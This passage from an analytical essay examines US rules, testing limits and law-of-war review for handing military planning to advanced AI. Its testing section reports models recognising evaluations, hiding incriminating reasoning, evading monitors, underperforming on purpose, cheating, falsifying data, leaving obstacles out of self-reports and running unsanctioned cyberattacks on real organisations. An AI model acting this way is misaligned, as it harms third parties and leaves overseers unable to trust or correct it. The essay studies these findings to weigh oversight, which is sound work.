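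Some powerful uses of AI do not go through this procedure, because the directive also excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. For example, Directive 3000.09 does not apply if the AI hacks enemy air-defence radars to shut them down. Horowitz said that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive would also not cover the cyberattacks that the Oversight Committee wants from Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, so the scenario's handover starts partly outside the directive's scope.

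### Is a planner a weapon?

Whether the directive covers an AI on the campaign rung depends on the meaning of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That dictionary has long defined the term broadly as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, people and services they need to function. Planning software that sends targets straight to launchers could fit this definition, but software that writes a plan for officers to carry out fits much less easily.

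Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for the wider reading in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They point out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and that software which assigns targets and decides when to strike can do the same things as a drone. In practice, they write, people still apply the category to the drone or missile that delivers the force. They want the new directive to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The paper also urges the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from every engagement.

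The definition CSIS proposes would close much of the gap, but it could still miss an AI that plans. If the AI runs the campaign while an officer approves every launch by hand, a human has intervened before each engagement, so the AI does not meet the proposed test and each missile counts as semi-autonomous. The arrangement that gives the AI the most authority would therefore need no senior review, while a new drone that hunted radars by itself would need three signatures before development and three more before fielding. This seems to me the policy's most serious loophole for superhuman AI, because a system that plans better than any general is more valuable for planning than for firing weapons.

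The Pentagon is already building software for this part of the job. In June 2026 it announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, described a network of AI agents and promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. That promise does not cover other decisions in a campaign, such as leaving the port undefended.

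The White House's June memorandum covers AI planners, at least on paper, because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Agencies must test this AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods. But it names no panel that must approve a planner before officers rely on it.

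### What changed in 2026

Bloomberg also found that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine is the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. A new chapter on the future predicts a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which roughly means that humans would veto actions rather than approve them. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, the doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

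The directive still applies despite the new doctrine, so a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it would still need senior review or an exemption. The doctrine's phrase "may require" is also not an order. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but it did not specify which decisions count as critical. That reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the chapter's account of a possible future. The people who plan forces and buy equipment use doctrine as a guide to what they should prepare for, so the chapter is some evidence that the Joint Staff treats full autonomy as a realistic option.

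The presidential memorandum gives little idea of what the new directive will contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and an annual review, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting privacy and civil liberties, but does not cover decisions to attack. The Pentagon could therefore keep the human-judgment standard, weaken it or drop it, and still comply. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not as worried about the update, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That is a good reason to expect weapons to hit their targets, but it is less reassuring about alignment, where the problem is which targets the system chooses.

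American diplomats have pushed for looser international rules. RTVI, citing the *Post*, reports that at UN talks in Geneva that ended on 4 September, they and their Russian counterparts removed several requirements from a draft text on autonomous weapons, including that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human check AI-selected targets before a strike. This is weak evidence about the revision, because the draft is only advisory and a government can oppose a rule abroad while keeping it at home. Still, the *Post* notes that the deleted passages resemble parts of the current directive.

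AI companies' own restrictions used to provide another check. In February and March, Anthropic, whose Claude models US forces use, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department has also ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If it enforces that policy, the only remaining limits will be those the government sets for itself.

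### What Congress might add

The Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill would turn some of these policies into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, which applies it to weapons. Because the bill applies it to planning, it would clearly cover the coastal command's planner. But like the directive, the bill doesn't specify what the judgment would involve, so an officer who skimmed the AI's campaign plan and signed it might satisfy the law.

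The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and details of safety tests to Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Horowitz, who oversaw the flexible 2023 directive, thinks Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

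A Senate committee has approved the bill, which was still pending in early October 2026. One provision would authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous forces, with its own budget line and career fields. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that this provision is only in the Senate version and may not be in the final act. Although the bill would restrict autonomy, the new command would have strong reasons to expand it.

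### Nuclear weapons and allied rules

US commitments are firmer on nuclear launch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections or enforcement. A month later, Congress stated in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. The Senate's 2026 bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide on a nuclear strike.

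A Biden-era rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions may no longer be in force. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* recounts. An accompanying framework barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. The White House also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so an equivalent rule may exist out of public view.

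The nuclear rules cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI could cause a nuclear war without making that decision. In *AI 2027*, undersea drones tail nuclear submarines. If those drones carried ordinary torpedoes, the nuclear rules would not clearly apply, even though an attack by the drones might start a nuclear war. Directive 3000.09 would cover them as offensive autonomous weapons, but the Deputy Secretary could waive the senior review it requires.

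Britain and NATO use similarly flexible wording. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so a weapon restricted to firing within a set area over the sea from midnight to six could qualify. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, along with clear human responsibility. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles use almost the same words.

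### Who can change the rules, and how fast

| Rule | Who can change or set it aside | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of one weapon | Deputy Secretary of Defense, by waiver | As soon as one official asks and the deputy signs |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders, or the president by ordering them to | At least eight months for the last revision; the current one has missed a 90-day deadline |
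| Joint targeting doctrine | The military's joint leadership | 19 months between the last two editions |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | On signature |
| US–China nuclear statement | Either government | At once |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually months |

Only the last of these needs agreement from anyone outside the executive branch. The others depend on people the president can order or replace, so a president and a few senior officials could remove the written rules within weeks. Judging by the written rules alone, the premise in *AI 2027* that rules would quickly stop constraining the military is plausible.

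Two memoranda from late September 2026 show what a defence secretary can do without Congress. In one, issued on 28 September, Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, and shooting down drones is an easier case than running a campaign. But it shifts the burden of proof towards the person who refuses, much as the Oversight Committee's vote does in *AI 2027*.

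Two days later, Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. According to National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law and only has to notify Congress within 60 days. But its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Delays can also occur within the executive branch. The Pentagon missed Trump's deadline for rewriting Directive 3000.09 by weeks, though the rewrite needed no vote in Congress.

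## What testing can show about a system more capable than its testers

When the weapon is an interceptor missile, testers know fairly well how to reach the "sufficient confidence" that Directive 3000.09 demands.

Military testers usually work in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check under controlled conditions that each part meets its specification. They might fire the coastal command's interceptors at target drones whose speed and height they know exactly. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the whole system in conditions as close to war as a range allows, with jamming, decoys and a team playing the enemy. Missiles are expensive, so a crew may fire only a few real ones. Testers compare those shots with a computer simulation, and if the results match, they run the simulation thousands of times in conditions they could never stage.

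Range tests can help predict how an interceptor will perform in war because the same physics applies in both settings and the interceptor cannot detect that it is being tested. Testers have neither advantage with an AI that runs a campaign, because its results depend on what an enemy decides to do and it may well detect the test.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

If a system fails in a fixed share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long run without failures would be very unlikely if *p* were large, so such a run lets testers rule out large values. By convention, they rule out any value that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximate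 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Whether 30,000 trials is a lot depends on what counts as a trial. The coastal AI classifies 2,000 radar tracks a day, so it would reach 30,000 in 15 days, and testers could check each classification against what the object turned out to be. For the AI's campaign plans, one trial is a whole campaign. Ten large exercises without a serious error would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

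One in 10,000 isn't an especially strict standard either. At 2,000 tracks a day, it allows an average of one wrong classification every five days. If an AI in control of strike missiles has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of launching an attack nobody ordered, it has about a 31% chance of doing so within ten years.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and that the field presents the same mix of situations as the tests. Both assumptions tend to fail in war. When every battery runs the same software, a jamming technique that defeats one will probably defeat them all in the same hour. An enemy also looks for a situation the testers missed and then repeats it. Years of testing did not prevent US Patriot batteries from shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

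The system in the field also has to be the one that was tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers would have had to run 400 trials a day to finish 30,000 on the older model before the newer one came out.

Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when they see one. A crew can see that an interceptor missed. But if the AI leaves the port undefended and the opposing team happens not to attack it, the testers might record a success.

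### When the system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. As a simple case, suppose the AI recognises a test with probability *r*, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and otherwise misbehaves at rate *q*. Suppose also that it never mistakes real operations for a test, so *q* is its rate of misbehaviour in the field. Testers then see misbehaviour at the lower rate *q*(1 − *r*). If they see none in *n* trials, they can infer that *q*(1 − *r*) is below about 3/*n*, so *q* is below about (3/*n*)/(1 − *r*).

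| Chance of recognising a test (*r*) | Informative trials out of 30,000 | Upper bound on misbehaviour in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | None |

At *r* = 0.99, a test programme that would otherwise show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 shows only that it is below 1 in 100. At a daily failure rate of 1 in 100, the AI would be more likely than not to misbehave within 70 days. Testers would need three million clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Disguising the tests better would help far more than adding trials, since cutting *r* from 0.99 to 0.9 makes each trial ten times as informative.

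Researchers usually estimate *r* for real models from the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, reported that signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less common, which is roughly what the formula assumes.

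OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI had its models redo tasks from its staff's coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra was aware of being evaluated only in those 9.6% of cases, the bound would barely rise, from 0.01% to 0.011%.

Researchers can count a model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down, and Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra could also deliberately underperform without detection, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.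 They therefore show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do, but a tester who relies on the written reasoning needs to know both its abilities and its tendencies.

The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports, quoting OpenAI's documentation, that the November model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess from two data points, though there is other evidence that models can learn a lot about their surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that an AI agent it put in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity despite initial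 countermeasures. The agent also reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

However, testers can make convincing tests if they have plenty of real records to copy. OpenAI built its coding test from records of real work, then asked another model to tell the real version of each task from the one involving Astra. The model chose wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI had more than 54,000 such tasks, while no armed force has records of even a hundred campaigns run by an AI.

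The formula also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which an AI takes the real world for a test. Anthropic traced four security incidents to evaluations in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and its attacks reached real organisations. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, or act carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. An AI that has fought thousands of simulated wars could mistake the start of a real one for another exercise, and might then see no reason for restraint.

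### What recent tests have found

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. The tests were simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The main limitation was that Astra might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real.

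Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. OpenAI reports that in an earlier round of the same evaluation, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This is good news for a commander, but two failures in 500 still leave an upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate, more than a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 standard. Orders in war also cannot list everything that an AI should leave alone.

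Astra tried to ask for permission first in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Help Net Security adds that the automated reply told the model to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At the coastal command, a system could similarly treat an automatic acknowledgement that an officer had set up for routine messages as approval for a strike.

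OpenAI has evidence for its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But in AISI's test, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. Both results can be right, because a model can become safer in ordinary office work and more dangerous when it faces a hard problem with unclear limits. A defence ministry would have to decide which test is more like war, and I think AISI's is.

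Apollo Research found a still larger improvement in a simulated research task, where Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. By the rule of three, this puts its rate in that situation below about 1 in 6,700. But all 20,000 runs came from one scenario, so the result is very little evidence of how Astra would behave in another. Shortly after the release, OpenAI added its own warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

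AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The instructions may be partly at fault. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. The testers were professionals running a routine evaluation, and they had not foreseen how the agents would interpret the lack of explicit rules.

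Testing can also lead a company under heavy commercial pressure to hold a model back. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply-chain attacks") links the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi, that model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. That last finding would especially worry a commander who relies on an AI's reports about the campaign it is running.

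Testers can also misjudge how capable a system is. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI stressed that such results show a model's minimum capabilities, not its upper limits. The network was small and had no human defenders. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

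One success proves that an AI can do something, but an AI that fails every test might still succeed with more time, better tools or a stronger reason to try. This matters for the coastal command because the easiest way to clear an AI for use is to argue that it could not do serious damage even if it wanted to, and that is the argument testers are least able to make about a superhuman system.

### Winning every wargame

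In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's record in wargames helps persuade the military. Suppose the coastal AI plays 100 wargames against the best available officers and wins them all. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 3% of further games against the same opponents under the same rules. A commander should take this seriously as evidence of skill.

Winning in simulation is weaker evidence about war, because the people who wrote the simulation decided what to include. If simulated ships never run out of fuel, a plan that depends on ships staying at sea for months can win every game. A system more capable than the people who wrote the simulation is also more likely to find such gaps, and may use them deliberately. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations,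 including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the model's scope or explicitly prohibited in order to achieve the goal.

The 100 wins are almost no evidence of alignment, because an AI that wants the missiles for its own purposes will try just as hard to win as a loyal one. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and this record is equally likely under both. A wargame is also about as obvious a test as anyone could design, so *r* is close to 1.

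Testers can still learn something from how an AI plays a wargame, even if they learn nothing from its score. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the governments of eight imaginary nations. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but the behavior of later ones has not been reassuring either.

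Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Every model chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a ministry's choice of supplier would affect how much unlawful harm to expect. The models also grew more tolerant of civilian deaths as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's measure of simulated casualties rising from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who stopped after the early turns would have underestimated the harm the models accepted later.

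In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, described in *AI Arms and Influence*. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. One model that was passive in open-ended games became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline, so a ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have underestimated how aggressive it could be.

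These studies do not predict how a specialised military system would behave. Drinkall says explicitly that the study used publicly available models and does not forecast what proprietary systems adapted for military use would do. Models may also treat an obvious game as a game rather than as a real crisis. The studies are more useful as a warning about test design, because behaviour changed with the model, the length of the crisis and the presence of a deadline, and a real campaign would vary in many more ways.

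### Who would do the testing

All this calls for more testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have someone outside the weapons programmes judge whether their results were good enough. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The army, navy and air force still run most trials through their own test agencies, but the office now has about half as many people to challenge them when they judge their own weapons too generously.

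The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. Six of the ten officials it surveyed had identified risks in using their projects in operations, KJZZ reports. Four said their projects' requirements did not conform to the department's responsible-AI guidelines. The ten projects come from more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are across the department.

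The GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies in the ten-person responsible-AI division during a reorganisation. Filling them would give project teams someone to consult, but it would not by itself produce a better test of a campaign planner, because the division mostly advises and trains others. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that, while the council was not meeting, four Pentagon components had problems that joint work could have eased.

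An earlier GAO report recommended changes to weapon testing in general, including involving testers earlier and making more use of "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Digital twins would help with interceptors because testers could run many more trials at little cost. But for an AI that can recognise a simulation, they increase *n* without changing *r*.

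In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was complaining about slow committees, so by "alignment" he may have meant agreement between offices rather than the aims of an AI. On either reading, a tester who wanted another six months would probably get little support from him.

### Soldiers, limits and safety cases

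A defender of delegation could reply that armies don't verify soldiers either. They give a lieutenant command of a missile battery without running 30,000 trials on her, and she always knows when she is in an exercise. This is a fair objection to demanding perfection. If the coastal AI misclassifies fewer radar tracks than a tired crew does, refusing to use it until it makes no mistakes would lead to more deaths.

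But armies have other evidence about the lieutenant. They have watched her for years, including when she did not expect it, and her superiors understand human motives because they share them. Her colleagues can refuse to go along with her. They also make different mistakes from hers, whereas a thousand copies of one AI could all make the same mistake at once. The comparison between the lieutenant and an AI is weakest when the AI plans a whole campaign. Generals sometimes turn on their governments, which is one reason governments divide power among several of them. An AI that planned everything would undo that division, and no human colleague could judge its plans as an equal.

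Limits on time and area are a better answer for some uses. If the coastal AI may fire only from midnight to six, over the sea, at missiles and drones, testers can concentrate on those conditions. The limits do not change the rule of three, but they reduce the damage from each failure, so a commander can reasonably accept a higher failure rate. They work best when something other than the AI enforces them, such as a lock on the launchers that the software cannot open. In AISI's test, Astra regularly considered the scope of its task in its reasoning but still often exceeded it.

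Useful limits are hard to write for an AI planner, because a campaign plan is supposed to affect the whole theatre for weeks. A commander could rule out the worst single act by keeping the long-range missiles out of the AI's control. But any useful planner would need the authority to move two batteries south and to hold back the squadron that could have replaced them. Together, those orders could leave the port indefensible even though each one stayed within the AI's limits.

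A safety case might show more than a single test, because it can combine test results with monitoring, hardware limits, checks on the model's internal workings and experience from less risky uses. If three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned system, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. A safety case is probably the best hope for verifying a system when no single test is enough, and it could be quite convincing for a system that only defends an air base at night.

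The calculation holds only if the three checks fail independently. An AI that can recognise a test and control its written reasoning can defeat two of them with much the same skill, and the combined chance of a miss could then be close to 10%. GPT-6 Astra moved in the wrong direction on both abilities at once. A safety case also holds only for what AISI calls "a particular training or deployment context", and conditions in a military campaign soon change. By the third week, the enemy might have new weapons, an ally might have dropped out, and half the radars might be gone. The people who wrote the safety case would have to decide whether it still applied while the AI continued to run the war.

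## Whether military lawyers could approve delegation

Suppose the testers give the coastal command's lawyers a file on the AI. It shows excellent results against missiles over the sea, much more limited results on choosing targets across the water, and a warning that the AI can probably tell when it is being tested. The lawyers must then say whether forces may lawfully use the system at all, and later whether a particular strike is lawful.

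### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974, but this requirement is a policy that it could loosen.

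An American reviewer asks whether a specific rule bans a weapon (as a treaty bans blinding lasers), whether its makers intend it to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot aim it at a military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The reviewer considers normal, intended use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

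This makes the review fairly permissive. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and software doesn't itself cause wounds, so the coastal AI's review would mostly depend on whether the system is indiscriminate. A lawyer could probably approve it for firing at missiles over the sea from midnight to six, because the testers have checked thousands of radar tracks and few civilians are nearby. She would need to know roughly what it will attack before approving it to choose targets across the water, but the testers are her best source and they can't tell her.

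The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It presents the ban as an application of the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that reading, a lawyer could already refuse to approve an unpredictable AI. But reviewers approve artillery, whose shells sometimes land far from their targets, and no rule specifies how much unpredictability is too much.

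A review also covers only the version the lawyers examined, so, like a test result, it can become outdated when the system learns or is updated. Neither Article 36 nor Directive 3000.09 specifies how big a change calls for a new review. The Cove proposes that Australia publish a trigger for repeating the review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system.

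An AI that chooses its own means creates a different problem. Suppose lawyers have separately approved the command's missiles, jammers and attack drones. At three in the morning, the AI works out that it can disable the enemy's radars by destroying a substation that also supplies a hospital, and it plans to strike at four. No lawyer has considered using the weapons together in this way. Article 36 covers methods as well as weapons, so a review might be due, but there would be only an hour to do it.

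Military lawyers may never review decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 also doesn't cover. The US Army's regulation defines a weapon by its intended effect, such as injuring people or destroying property, and includes the components the weapon needs to operate. A program that aims launchers probably counts as a component, but one that recommends where to send them next week probably doesn't. Article 36 uses the broader phrase "means or method of warfare", and The Cove cites legal scholars who think AI can itself be a method of warfare.

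### One strike on a command post

The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Passing a weapons review does not establish that a particular attack meets these requirements.

Suppose an enemy headquarters across the water is directing missiles at the port. The AI locates it, with 92% confidence, in a former customs office 40 metres from a five-storey block of flats, where it estimates that 30 people are asleep. It is using radio intercepts, satellite pictures of vehicles outside the office, and data on the phones active in the flats. It predicts another salvo within the hour.

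Under the rule of distinction, a building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The customs office qualifies because it is used as a headquarters, so it may stop qualifying if the headquarters staff leave. The attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, but the law doesn't set a percentage for how certain they must be. If the AI's confidence scores are accurate, 50 strikes on targets scored at 92% would hit about four buildings with no headquarters in them. Under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, commanders must presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Someone still has to decide whether 92% is enough or whether to take twenty minutes to send a drone for another look.

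The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The AI offers three options.

| Option | Chance of disabling the headquarters | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large missile now | 95% | 6 |
| Small missile now | 70% | 1.5 |
| Large missile at 10 a.m., when half the residents are out | 95%, if the staff have not moved | 3 |

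An AI may well produce better estimates than any officer could, but the estimates don't show whether six deaths would be excessive, because the law doesn't set how many civilian deaths are acceptable for disabling a headquarters. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would conclude, and reasonable commanders disagree. Testers therefore have no agreed answers to score the AI against, so "99% accurate at proportionality" would not mean very much.

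An AI that also runs the campaign affects the comparison in another way. Suppose it moved two batteries south last week and left the port exposed. The headquarters now poses a greater threat to the port, so destroying the headquarters brings a greater military advantage, which can justify more civilian deaths. An officer who reviews only tonight's strike may not realise that the AI's earlier decisions made it look necessary.

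The rule of precautions requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, give a warning when circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. A machine could be very good at much of this, since it can compare hundreds of warheads, angles and times in seconds. However, phone data used to estimate how many people are in a building misses small children, and the building may have taken in families from a bombed village the day before. Part of the human's job is to consider what information is missing and ask someone who might know. If a missile takes eight minutes to arrive, a person or machine must also keep watching the building and be able to divert the missile.

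The Cove suggests five questions for a legal officer to ask before an AI-recommended strike. One is whether the command can distinguish the target as lawful using evidence it holds "independent of the AI". For the customs office, the answer may be no, because the AI chose which intercepts mattered, matched them to the pictures and estimated the number of residents. The officer could ask for the raw material, but couldn't read it in the thirty seconds she has.

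### Can the judgment be handed over?

The *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not on weapons. A missile can't have a legal obligation, so nobody needs to show that it makes legal judgments. The person who uses it must do so in a discriminate and proportionate way. A commander who decides that every missile entering a defined area over the sea is a lawful target may let a machine act on that decision. The manual adds that autonomy can improve compliance, for example by guiding a munition more precisely.

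Russia went further at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

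The ICRC says states must ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", as Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Its detailed proposals are narrower. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can change status, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The customs office could change status in the same way, so the proposed rule would not allow an autonomous weapon to attack it, though the coastal AI could still shoot down missiles.

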